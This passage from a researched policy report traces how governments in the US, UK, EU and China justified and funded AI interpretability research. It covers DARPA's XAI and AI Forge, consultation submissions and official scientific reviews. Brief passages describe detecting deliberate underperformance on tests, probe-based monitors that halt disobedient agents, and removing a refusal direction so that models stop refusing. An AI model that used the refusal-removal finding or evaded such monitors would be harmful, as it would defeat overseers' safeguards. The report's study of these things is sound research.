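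Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford made 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and getting public services to use AI. He does not mention interpretability or explainability.

Two of Clifford's recommendations come close to mentioning interpretability. He wanted the government to keep supporting research by the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, on "model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience". Foundational safety could well include interpretability, but he did not define the term. He also wanted new assurance tools, including ones that check whether AI systems "perform as claimed and work as intended", though behavioural testing alone could be enough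 for such a check.

The government largely accepted the recommendations, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). A month later Kyle (2025) told parliament that he was renaming the institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had always had, so the name change alone is very weak evidence about the institute's interest in interpretability.

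In their published plans, Britain and the United States moved in opposite directions during 2025. These plans are a poor basis for ranking the two governments, because the British government has paid for interpretability research that Clifford's plan does not mention. The section on budgets compares what each government funded.

### Copied or independent

Similar wording in several national strategies could mean that the governments reached the same conclusion independently, or that they drew on the same documents. An obvious candidate for a shared source is the AI principles adopted in May 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One of these principles is called "transparency and explainability".

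The British wording probably comes from the OECD principles. The name is almost the same, and the government said in its white paper that its principles built on the OECD's. The French report and China's 2017 plan cannot have drawn on the OECD principles, because both came out earlier.

In January 2019, Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance that asked companies to make decisions that use AI "explainable, transparent and fair". The framework suggests telling a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, such as a lower level of debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this type of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in 2017.

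Villani's recommendations for France clearly drew on the DARPA programme, because he named it and recommended each of its three lines of research. A match that detailed would be good evidence of borrowing even if he had not named the programme. A shared phrase like "black box" is much weaker evidence, because engineers everywhere use it.

It is harder to judge whether the American plan of 2016 influenced China's. The State Council wrote in 2017 that the major developed countries were issuing AI plans and that China had to compete with them, so its officials had very likely read the American one. But the American plan raised concerns about users who could not follow a system's results, while the State Council placed interpretability alongside generalisation, a model's ability to handle cases it has not seen before. Interpretability and generalisation were both standard research topics by then,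 and Chinese scientists could easily have suggested them without drawing on the American plan.

The later Chinese framework uses some international vocabulary. China Daily quotes a commentator named Hong, who says that version 2.0 brings China further into line with international norms and responds to ideas such as "trustworthy AI". TC260 published both versions with an official English translation, so it clearly wanted foreigners to read them. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic, partly because the first version led to Chinese standards. The OECD principle is largely about letting people understand and challenge decisions that affect them, whereas TC260 is concerned with tracing and correcting faults. This is closer to an engineer's concern, and it may well have come from the engineers at the research laboratories and companies that helped to write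 the framework.

Britain mostly adopted an international formula, and France adopted an American research programme. China's 2024 framework is the best candidate for an independent argument, and it also comes closest to calling for an explanation of a model's internal workings. Counting the national strategies that mention explainability would therefore exaggerate how many governments had reached their own view.

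## Consultation records: who asked for the US commitments

Borrowing is easier to trace in the interpretability passage of America's AI Action Plan, because the White House consulted the public before publishing the plan. OSTP and NITRD invited comments in the Federal Register (2025) on February 6 and accepted them until March 15. NITRD (2025) published 10,068 responses. At least one was entirely about interpretability, and the White House later did part of what it proposed. But the official who wrote most of the plan had already called for interpretability research four months before the comment deadline.

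Officials had also asked for comments in 2018, before the first update of the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. That consultation matters less here because the 2019 update reprinted the explainability passage from 2016. Requests for explainability research in 2018 may have given officials a reason to keep the passage, but they can't have been its source.

### The interpretability researchers' request

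Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the White House in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that current AI systems are black boxes and that developers cannot build many ambitious applications until people understand these systems. David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University. His three co-authors came from MIT, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that audits AI systems.

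Bau and colleagues compared interpretability to biochemistry. Leading drug companies develop new medicines from detailed knowledge of genes and chemistry rather than by guessing, and the group expected the AI industry to develop in the same way. As a sign of progress, they cited researchers who had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. The researchers taught these concepts to top grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion.

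Bau and colleagues complained mainly about access. Researchers studying reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long internal monologue, were mostly using R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The group thought OpenAI's reasoning models were better, but outsiders could not look inside them. In the group's view, this had put Chinese AI in the lead in the newest interpretability work.

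Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that tries to solve this problem. A researcher sends code to a secure system that holds the model. The code runs there and can read or change the model's internal calculations, while the weights stay on the system. A company could therefore let outsiders study its model without letting competitors copy it. Bau and colleagues wanted this kind of access to become a national standard.

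They clearly wrote with their reader in mind. The executive order that commissioned the plan was about America's "AI dominance", and they put "dominance" in their title. They also stood to gain, since their first recommendation was sustained funding for initiatives such as Bau's own. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it should be counted as one request, because the four authors come from a small field and wrote together.

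### What the White House took up

| Request by Bau and colleagues | Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Sustained funding for interpretability research, through NSF, DARPA, the Energy Department and others | A DARPA-led programme with CAISI and NSF, but no sum |
| A working group on interpretability and control standards at NIST, the federal standards agency | No working group; CAISI, which is part of NIST, works with DARPA |
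| Dedicated computing for interpretability from NSF and the Energy and Defense Departments | Wider access to computing for researchers in general |
| A standard for access to the internals of closed models | No such standard; encouragement of open-weight models |

The submission from Bau and colleagues matches the US commitments most closely in its choice of institutions. It listed DARPA and NSF among the bodies that should fund the research, and the White House gave both a role. But DARPA had started a large programme on explainable AI years earlier, so an official choosing an agency to run a new one could easily have thought of it without the submission.

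The wording matches less well. The White House plan and the submission by Bau and colleagues both put "interpretability" next to "control", but AI safety researchers often do that. The plan's passage doesn't use the submission's more distinctive language, such as "computational transparency" and the comparison with biochemistry. This is only weak evidence against borrowing. Bau and colleagues had agreed on their first page that the government could reuse the contents without attribution, so an official could have reworded the idea without crediting them.

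The reasons also differ. Bau and colleagues gave commercial and scientific reasons and mentioned the Defense Department only as a source of money and computing. The White House argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, matches the defence argument more closely. It points to a growing wish to use AI in military and intelligence work. The federation warns that doubts about reliability may slow adoption where the stakes are high, and quotes a similar 2021 warning from a national commission on AI. It recommends investment in interpretability research, research agreements between interpretability experts and government agencies, and a preference for interpretable AI in federal purchasing. The first recommendation resembles the plan. The White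 House did not adopt the last, and instead asked for neutral models in its order on purchases.

The memo probably came too late to be the source, because it cites Amodei's April 2025 essay on interpretability, which was published after the consultation had closed. The 2021 quotation is more useful because it shows that people in Washington were making the argument about adoption long before the plan.

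### Groups that asked for other things

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favours some AI regulation, sent the White House 26 recommendations on subjects from bioweapons to battery chemistry. None mentions interpretability. The closest is a request to fund the federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, so that the United States could lead in the science of AI reliability. The group argued that businesses will not fully embrace AI until it can avoid major errors. Studying a model's internals is one way to work on reliability, as are testing and retraining.

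Yet when the plan came out, Brandie Nonnecke, senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote in the group's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness was central to the plan. The plan names no sum for any of the three. Someone who saw only Nonnecke's reaction could easily conclude that the group had got what it asked for.

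The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, responded to the consultations on both the Action Plan and the new R&D plan. Its researcher Joe O'Brien called the DARPA programme and the promised place in the R&D plan "great to see". He wanted the government to add other research on security and reliability, particularly on subjects that companies neglect.

IAPS staff pointed to their influence on other parts of the plan. One wrote that the institute had championed location verification, a way to check where advanced chips are, and had published the first full report on it. Nobody made a similar claim about interpretability, not even O'Brien, who did mention the institute's earlier work on sharing information about AI threats. This is only weak evidence that IAPS had not asked for the passage, since people do not always claim credit.

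Other respondents led with broader aims. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and two partner centres (Stanford HAI, 2025) put open innovation first and scientific innovation second. Interpretability research could fall under either.

Some readers of the finished plan missed the passage. Five days after publication, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooks. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) acknowledged the passage but objected that the White House had not considered how much worse the black-box problem would become with more powerful AI.

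### The drafter's account

Dean Ball joined OSTP in April 2025 and worked mainly on the Action Plan, as he told Derek Thompson in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026). He had previously worked at think tanks and written a newsletter on AI policy. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said he personally "held the pen" for most of the process, and that by late April the text was about 75% similar to the version the White House published in July.

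Ball read the public comments and told Statecraft that many were very helpful and a few extremely so, giving comments on power for data centres as an example. He had also learned from dairy farmers' groups and wanted a section on agriculture, but left it out because he had too few proposals he was confident in. He said he had done most of the research for the plan before he joined the White House. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he advised anyone taking a government policy job to arrive with their ideas "pretty well baked", because there is no time to develop them afterwards.

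Shortly after the November 2024 election, Ball published the essay *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that major AI risks, and related topics "like interpretability and alignment", deserved serious scientific study. He thought these risks were still mostly theoretical and did not justify strict regulation any time soon. He suggested that a Republican administration could hire good technical people and let them work on the problem. The Action Plan similarly has the government organise research and places no duties on AI companies. In this respect it is closer to Ball's essay than to the submission from Bau and colleagues, who also wanted an access standard.

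The essay does not explain the emphasis on defence. Ball explained it in August 2025, after leaving the government, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability and control were deeply important for the military. He had noticed that o3, an OpenAI model, could infer that its user had worked on AI policy at the White House. He wondered whether this changed its answers, and thought nobody understood such effects very well. A commander relying on a model would want to know whether it was tailoring its advice to them. Ball expected DARPA to invest significantly in these questions.

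Ball may have held this view all along, or he may have picked it up while negotiating with the agencies. He sent each agency the paragraphs and recommended actions that concerned it, and spent about two and a half months agreeing the text with them. The Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NSF would all have seen the interpretability passage, and any of them could have asked for changes. Comparing the April draft with the July text would show whether the defence argument was there from the start.

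### Whether the comments made a difference

Bau and colleagues' submission could have had some influence on the Action Plan, because the consultation closed before Ball arrived and the submission was available to him throughout. The second consultation of 2025, on the still unpublished R&D plan, is much less likely to have had any, because most of the Action Plan already existed when it opened.

Counting the submissions that mentioned interpretability would not show whose request led to the commitments either. Ball found a small number of comments far more useful than the rest, so one persuasive submission could have had more effect than hundreds of brief ones. People also contacted him privately, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he usually had 30 to 40 unread messages from people who wanted him to meet them, read something or think about something. The published comments are therefore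 only part of the lobbying, and other parts may have been more effective.

The strongest evidence against a large effect is that Ball already wanted the research. It was also easy for the White House to recommend. Ball told Statecraft that he chose actions agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, and that the plan contains no "shalls". A DARPA programme met that test, at least on paper. A new access standard for companies' models would have been a much bigger step, and would have required the White House to persuade companies that prefer to keep their models closed.

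DARPA and NSF started a programme called AI Forge in 2026. According to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*, it covers interpretability, control and robustness, the same three subjects as the plan. The next section examines whether the recommendation led to any spending. In June 2026, when Ball was about to join OpenAI, he estimated that 30 to 40% of his to-do list for the plan was done. The successes listed in the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* are in nuclear energy, electricity grid connections and military adoption of AI.

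The opacity claim reached the second level of influence, as a stated reason for the policy. There is much less evidence that the people who submitted the claim influenced the policy. Bau and colleagues asked for federal interpretability research, and four months later the White House recommended some. Their submission may have affected details such as which agencies to name, but the plan would probably have had a section on interpretability without it. Michael Kratsios's choice of Ball to draft the plan looks more important than any of the 10,068 comments, although another drafter could have heard the same arguments from the Pentagon.

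## Budgets and research programmes

The interpretability programme that the White House recommended in 2025 now exists as AI Forge, but no total budget appears to be public. Funding is much easier to trace for an earlier DARPA programme, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA budgeted about $73 million for its first four fiscal years. XAI is also the best example of a government funding research because AI models are hard to understand. Most other public programmes combine interpretability with related subjects, and outsiders can rarely tell how much money went to each.

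### Why DARPA started the Explainable AI programme

DARPA drew up its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015, according to the website of XAITK, the software toolkit that came out of it. That was a year before the Obama administration's R&D plan.

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals, gives the agency's reasons. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print out the steps that led to an answer. But they were expensive to build and broke down easily in the real world. Machine learning models worked better, but they formed their own internal representations and were "more opaque". DARPA argued that their inability to explain their decisions to users would limit how useful AI could be, especially to the military.

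This opacity claim is about the people who use AI systems. DARPA's examples included an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to investigate activity that software has flagged as suspicious, and a test operator who has to decide which missions an autonomous vehicle can handle. Like the refused loan applicant, both want a reason they can understand. They also want to know when the system is likely to fail, which the applicant does not need.

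Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" for the programme's name because it wanted to make AI understandable through effective explanations. David Gunning, who managed the programme, called machine learning models "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand" in his November 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

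DARPA suggested three ways to make models more explainable. Researchers could modify neural networks so that they learned more readable features, or train a second network to describe what the first was doing. They could replace neural networks with models that have a readable structure, such as lists of rules. Or they could explain an existing model using only its inputs and outputs. DARPA's example of this approach was LIME, which was then a few months old.

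Only the work on neural networks' features overlaps much with mechanistic interpretability. A team could use DARPA funding to build a good black-box explainer without examining the model's weights.

### Teams and budget

Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked on analysing data, three on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

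One of the eleven teams, led by Charles River Analytics, did work fairly close to today's interpretability research. As Gunning and Aha describe it, the team probed a network's internals to find how the network represented user-defined concepts. The team then systematically added and removed those concepts and measured how the output changed. Software turned the results into a short narrative for the user. According to Charles River Analytics, the team's four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

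The programme has its own line in the Pentagon's budget books, which is unusual for research on this subject. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (February 2018) puts spending at $11.1 million in fiscal year 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, an estimate of $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These total about $73 million. The actual total may differ, because agencies do not always get what they request (DARPA had originally requested $22 million for 2019) and the programme continued into 2021.

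In both books, DARPA justified the funding by saying that developers, users and senior leaders would not feel confident enough to deploy AI systems that could not explain themselves. It added that most machine learning systems gave either no explanation or one that was too detailed or meant nothing to the user.

DARPA also funded Assured Autonomy, which addressed the same concern by trying to guarantee that learning systems stay within safety limits. DARPA described it as an outgrowth of the XAI programme. Its researchers used mathematical verification, simulation and monitors that detect when conditions no longer resemble the training data. Researchers can sometimes prove that a drone will stay within its permitted area even if they do not know why it turns left. For 2020 DARPA requested $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, almost as much as for XAI.

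### How the teams tested explanations on users

DARPA did not think a computer could measure how good an explanation was. The teams had to give people a task and see whether the explanations helped.

Suppose an analyst is looking through a large collection of videos for certain activities. The system picks out a clip, labels it as two trucks being loaded, and gives its reasons. The analyst decides whether to report it. Gunning and Aha list four versions of such an experiment:

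- the system gives its recommendations without explanations
- it explains every recommendation
- it gives only part of each explanation
- the user works with an ordinary, state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself

Comparing the first two shows what the explanations add, and the partial version helps show which parts of an explanation matter. The comparison with the ordinary system is important because an explainable model might be less accurate, and users could then be better off with the opaque one.

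The evaluators could measure success by asking users whether an explanation was clear and useful, testing whether users could predict what the system would do next, and checking whether users made better decisions. They also wanted to measure "appropriate" trust, or relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Getting users to correct the system's errors was listed as "extra credit".

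These measures can give conflicting results. A user may like an explanation and decide no better than before, or may come to trust a system that is wrong. The measures are also weak evidence that an explanation is true. If a made-up reason leads the analyst to the right decision, it scores well on task performance, although a user who believed it would probably do worse at predicting the system's behaviour in new cases. An auditor who wants to know what the model is computing would need a different test.

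### What the programme found

Gunning and three colleagues published a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021. The teams' studies involved about 12,700 participants, most of them online and unsupervised.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. The explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and an explanation that took too much effort to read could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single method suits everyone, because different users need different explanations.

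One team in the programme compared four configurations of two kinds of explanation. Some had significant strengths, but none was clearly best. Research outside the programme has also been mixed, with some studies finding that explanations improve people's decisions and others finding no effect or even harm.

DARPA got a good deal of evidence about when explanations help, but no general way to find out how a neural network works, which it had not really requested.

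### Whether the military adopted anything

On the programme's original web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised that the programme would end with a library of software modules that others could refine for defence or commercial use. XAITK hosts that library as a toolkit.

There is little evidence of military use. In May 2022 the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) published *XAI*, a short profile of the programme. It repeats the aim of giving future developers a range of methods but does not name a weapon, vehicle or intelligence system that uses one. The profile shows that the testers were interested in the programme. The armed forces may have used the methods without saying so, so the lack of named systems does not prove that nobody adopted them.

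The Action Plan provides a little more evidence that XAI did not solve the Pentagon's problem, since the White House was still making much the same complaint nearly nine years after DARPA's call for proposals. But the programme began before large language models became widespread, and methods for explaining why a classifier picked out a truck do not easily carry over to a model that writes reports.

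### Did the opacity claim decide the funding?

DARPA's XAI programme clearly meets the first three of the four levels of influence. DARPA mentioned the opacity of machine learning, gave it as the reason for the programme, and created a budget line for methods to reduce it. The evidence comes from DARPA's own documents, including budget books, which are harder to dismiss as rhetoric than a strategy's introduction.

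The fourth level concerns whether DARPA would have decided differently without the claim that machine learning systems are opaque, and it probably would have. If officials had believed that these systems could already explain themselves, the programme would have had no purpose. Most policies in which interpretability comes up don't depend on the claim in this way. A government can have many reasons to test frontier models or to require human review of loans, so it could drop the opacity claim and keep the policy.

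DARPA may mainly have wanted research on teamwork between soldiers and machines, and presented it as research on explanation because that was the most attractive way to describe it. The psychology team and the work on user interfaces fit that reading. Ruling it out would require the agency's internal papers from 2015, which would show what alternatives it considered. The claim that models were opaque also cannot account for the size of the budget, since officials could have agreed with it completely and still have spent $10 million or $200 million.

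Even so, DARPA's decision rests more directly on a claim about understanding AI than any other funding decision covered here. The claim was that users lacked explanations. DARPA was not responding to researchers who said that nobody understood neural networks' mechanisms, a claim the White House made in 2025.

### AI Forge and the promise of 2025

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026, a little over ten months after the Action Plan. The programme almost certainly came from the plan, since DARPA (2026) describes the programme's three subjects as Action Plan priorities and quotes the plan's recommendation in a footnote. NSF presents AI Forge as a joint programme that works closely with CAISI.

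The justification for this research has changed less than the technology. On its AI Forge web page, DARPA says it wants AI that is more reliable and predictable in high-stakes settings and "understandable to its operators". It expects the research to help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Officials had hoped for much the same from XAI.

But AI Forge depends on AI companies in a way that XAI did not. DARPA told universities in a request for information that it had defined the research problems at a workshop with eight frontier AI companies. It wants to combine the universities' expertise with the companies' more capable systems. DARPA also says it will concentrate on needs specific to national security and will not duplicate commercial research. Ideally, the companies would then start to invest in the same directions. This partly addresses the White House's concern, in its 2028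 budget memo, about public money crowding into fields that already have plenty of private capital.

The amounts are much less clear. Griffin (2026), on the blog of a company that helps applicants find grants, reports that individual projects will receive between $750,000 and $3 million, and that the June report lists 15 research challenges. If DARPA funded exactly one project per challenge, the programme would cost about $11 million to $45 million. This is only an illustration, since DARPA may fund several projects on one challenge and none on another, but it suggests that AI Forge could easily turn out smaller than XAI.

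Universities had until June 22 to describe their expertise, computing facilities and links with national security. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* explains that their answers would shape a call for abstracts, followed by a first "Pitch Day". DARPA does not appear to have published a list of awards.

Meanwhile the programme has grown. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the page of a network for participants, lists a fourth area, AI assurance. It describes the interpretability work as predicting failures as they emerge, and establishing what caused them and how to correct them. Understanding a model's mechanism would help with both, though a team might predict failures well enough by watching the model's behaviour closely.

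AI Forge fulfils part of the 2025 promise, since DARPA started the programme with the partners the White House had named. It is still unknown whether the programme will fund a significant amount of interpretability research, and the promised R&D plan is outstanding.

### Cuts at the National Science Foundation

While the White House was giving NSF new work, the agency was cancelling grants, which Senator Baldwin complained about. The administration also asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for fiscal year 2026 from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion.

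Kratsios told lawmakers in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science, which does not require studying how the AI works.

The cuts did not stop AI Forge, but they may have weakened it, because the programme relies on university researchers, and a laboratory that has lost its grants may have fewer students and less computing to offer. The overall effect is hard to judge because neither NSF's contribution to AI Forge nor the number of cancelled interpretability grants appears to be public. For example, if NSF had cancelled $5 million of interpretability research and then put $5 million into AI Forge, the government would have announced a new programme without adding any money.

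NSF had already funded some work of this kind. In 2023 it started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with Open Philanthropy. The partners planned to spend $20 million, and NSF announced the first $10.9 million that autumn. Applicants could propose ways to inspect a model's internal logic and find behaviour that black-box tests would miss. This was one of many eligible topics, and several of the winning projects were about safe control of robots and vehicles.

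CAISI has much less to spend. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for all its work, which was mostly on testing and standards. Even if the institute had spent a tenth of that on interpretability, the amount would have been less than XAI spent in a typical month of 2018.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The British government pays for interpretability research. In 2023 it gave £100 million in initial funding to the body that became the AI Security Institute. The institute has a team that studies the internal workings of models, for example to detect when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The institute has not published a separate budget for that team.

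In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. It began with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. Interpretability is one of many subjects it supports, along with game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. The total includes public money and contributions of cash or computing from OpenAI, Anthropic and other partners.

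Britain's largest single programme in the area is Safeguarded AI, for which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British counterpart of DARPA, set aside £59 million. The programme's original plan was to describe the relevant part of the world in a mathematical model, state what counts as safe, and require a proof that an AI system's actions stay within those bounds. An electricity grid operator could then accept a plan from an AI that nobody understands, provided that the proof is correct. Counting the £59 million as interpretability spending would be a mistake, because the programme is closer to an attempt to do without interpretability.

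The European Union funds explainable AI through its research programme, Horizon Europe. A 2024 call for proposals on "Explainable and Robust AI" was worth about €15 million. In China, the National Natural Science Foundation runs a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" methods for the next generation of AI. The plan's wording closely matches the State Council's 2017 goal, which is decent evidence that the goal led to grants.

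| Programme | Amount | Part for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, XAI | About $73 million budgeted for 2017 to 2020 | All for explainability; an unknown part for networks' internals |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | One permitted topic |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million per project | One of four areas |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | One of many areas |
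| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Little, by design |
| EU, "Explainable and Robust AI" call | About €15 million | Combined with robustness |

### What a combined budget hides

If a university won $3 million from AI Forge to build a monitor for AI agents, DARPA could reasonably classify the project as interpretability, control or robustness research. The monitor would use an interpretability method, a probe, to read an agent's activations. It would control the agent by stopping it if it seemed about to disobey an instruction. The researchers would also have to make the probe robust to attackers trying to fool it.

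Counting the whole $3 million as interpretability funding makes the total too high, while counting only the grants filed under that heading leaves this project out. Splitting the money equally gives a precise but arbitrary figure. The best solution would be to read each project's description and final report, but agencies often publish little more than a title and an abstract.

Combined budgets also make it harder to tell what effect a claim had. An official who cares only about attacks on military AI could support AI Forge to improve robustness, and one worried that nobody understands the models could support it too, so the programme's existence does not show which argument persuaded them. This is less of a problem for XAI, because explanation was its only subject.

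### Public and private money

Companies and philanthropists probably spend more on interpretability than governments do, though the figures are incomplete. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers helped to write to the White House in 2025, raised $150 million from investors in February 2026, about twice what DARPA budgeted for XAI over four years. Goodfire can keep that money for years and also has to build products, so the sum is not a measure of its research spending. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have or have had interpretability teams, but they do not publish what these cost.

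Open Philanthropy said in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research through one call for proposals. Interpretability featured in several of the call's 21 research areas, so its share of philanthropic funding is as hard to work out as its share of public funding.

Public money may still matter more than its share of funding suggests, because universities can study models against their developers' wishes. They also normally publish what they find, while a company may keep a useful method to itself. But grants alone will not give academics the access to closed models that Bau and colleagues asked for.

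## Official scientific assessments of how mature interpretability research is

Governments also commissioned scientific reviews of AI, so they did not have to rely on companies or lobbyists to learn how well anyone understood the models. Between October 2023 and July 2026, the reviewers reached much the same conclusion each time, that interpretability research was making progress but could not yet show that a model was safe. Most researchers in the field would have agreed. None of the strategies or research programmes covered so far is known to have cited this conclusion as its reason.

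### Britain's paper for the Bletchley summit

The first of these reviews was the UK government's *Frontier AI* (October 2023), a discussion paper that officials wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Eight outside experts commented on it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but officials noted that it did not represent the experts' views or government policy. For an annex on future risks, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) did desk research and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023.

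Officials described studying an AI system's internals and testing its behaviour as two ways to check it. They wrote that developers could observe what their models did but understood little about the mechanisms behind it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability had "only managed to explain a small fraction of behaviours in toy models". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model, could be unreliable or misleading. Officials did not hedge these statements, although they hedged many of their statements about future AI.

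They did not advise relying on interpretability. They observed that many people had turned to behavioural tests because looking inside the models was so hard. These tests could not cover every situation either, and officials concluded that AI risks needed more research.

Good evidence supported the verdict on saliency maps. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues had replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the networks had learned.

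"Toy models" was a little harsh, though officials were right about the systems that companies were selling. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out how GPT-2 small, a real language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 components that together detect the repeated name and copy the other one. But this was one narrow skill, and GPT-2 small has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3.

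Andreessen Horowitz gave Parliament a very different account. The section on testimony covers how that account relates to the 2024 House of Lords report.

### The interim international report

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a regular scientific report on advanced AI, with Bengio as its chair. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version, came out in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Britain provided the secretariat, but the independent experts controlled the content.

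They reviewed published research and did no experiments of their own. They accepted work that had not passed peer review if it met criteria such as a clear method and a fair discussion of objections. This mattered for interpretability because AI companies publish much of their research on their own websites.

The experts called interpretability research "nascent". Their main concern was that researchers usually have no independent way to check a method's results, such as a finding that a network stores a certain concept in a certain place. They mentioned several "interpretability illusions", cases in which a method had produced a convincing but misleading account.

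Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had described such a case in 2021. They collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. A neuron could seem to respond to a single simple theme in sentences from one dataset and to a different theme in sentences from another, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

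Because of such cases, the experts wanted to judge interpretability methods by their performance on practical tasks, such as finding a flaw that someone had planted in a model. The methods had a poor record by that standard. They often gave conflicting results and did not consistently outperform simpler techniques. Mechanistic interpretability was not yet competitive with other ways of analysing models for practical purposes.

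The experts were most confident that no existing method could rule out harmful behaviour or support a formal guarantee. They were less sure about the practical value of current techniques and wrote that their usefulness for rigorous assessments was "debated". They recommended layers of different safeguards, so that no single method would have to work every time, but did not tell governments what to do.

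Outside researchers had reached a similar view two months earlier. *Safety Cases* (2024) examined how a developer might argue that a model is safe enough to release. An argument from interpretability could be strong in principle, because it would cover everything the model computes. But the tools of the time gave only a "hazy understanding", and could miss dangerous reasoning if they worked at too coarse a resolution. The paper suggested that moderately strong interpretability arguments might be achievable soon.

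The interim report went out of date in one respect four days after its publication, when Anthropic announced that it had used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then selling. The result showed that the method could work on more than small networks, but not that it made anyone safer.

### The first full report, January 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had 96 contributors and covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. It discussed the new work on features, including some that corresponded to errors in code or descriptions of how to make drugs. Its overall judgement was almost the same as the interim report's. Both described techniques for explaining why a model produced a particular output as "severely limited", and the 2025 report described research as still nascent.

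The experts were slightly more positive about usefulness than in 2024, when they had said that mechanistic interpretability was not yet competitive. They now said it was unclear whether interpretability would become useful enough to substantially inform model training and testing. They also described a small study in which an AI agent used interpretability tools to inspect another model, and they saw "no clear barrier" to doing this on a larger scale.

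One of the experts' examples shows that a partial understanding can be powerful. Researchers had found that many open-weight models represent the refusal of harmful requests as roughly one direction in their activations, and that removing this direction produces a model that rarely refuses. The experts judged that attackers still had the advantage overall, but thought that further progress might favour defenders of closed models, since attackers cannot access those models' internals.

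The experts gave firmer warnings about explanations. Methods for explaining outputs could help developers monitor a system, but they could also be inaccurate or oversimplify what the model was doing, and asking a language model to explain itself could be misleading. The experts said that nobody could quantify the risk of unexpected failures, so they advised policymakers to focus frameworks for safety training on searching for new failures and responding to them.

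Sharkey and colleagues published their review of open problems in the same month, and the two assessments agree closely. The review's 29 authors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Most of them worked on interpretability and had reason to present it favorably. They wrote that its concepts and methods both had to improve before it could deliver many of its practical benefits.

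### Mixed results in 2025

Researchers learned a lot about the limits of interpretability in the months after the first full report. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models, whose weights were random. The features were about as readable as those from trained models by the usual automated measures, so a readable feature was weaker evidence of understanding than many people had assumed.

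In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of methods for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways the detectors had not seen in training. A plain linear probe detected them almost perfectly, while detectors built on features from a sparse autoencoder did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar disguises. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test covered one task at one company, but it was the kind of comparison with simpler methods that the international experts had asked for.

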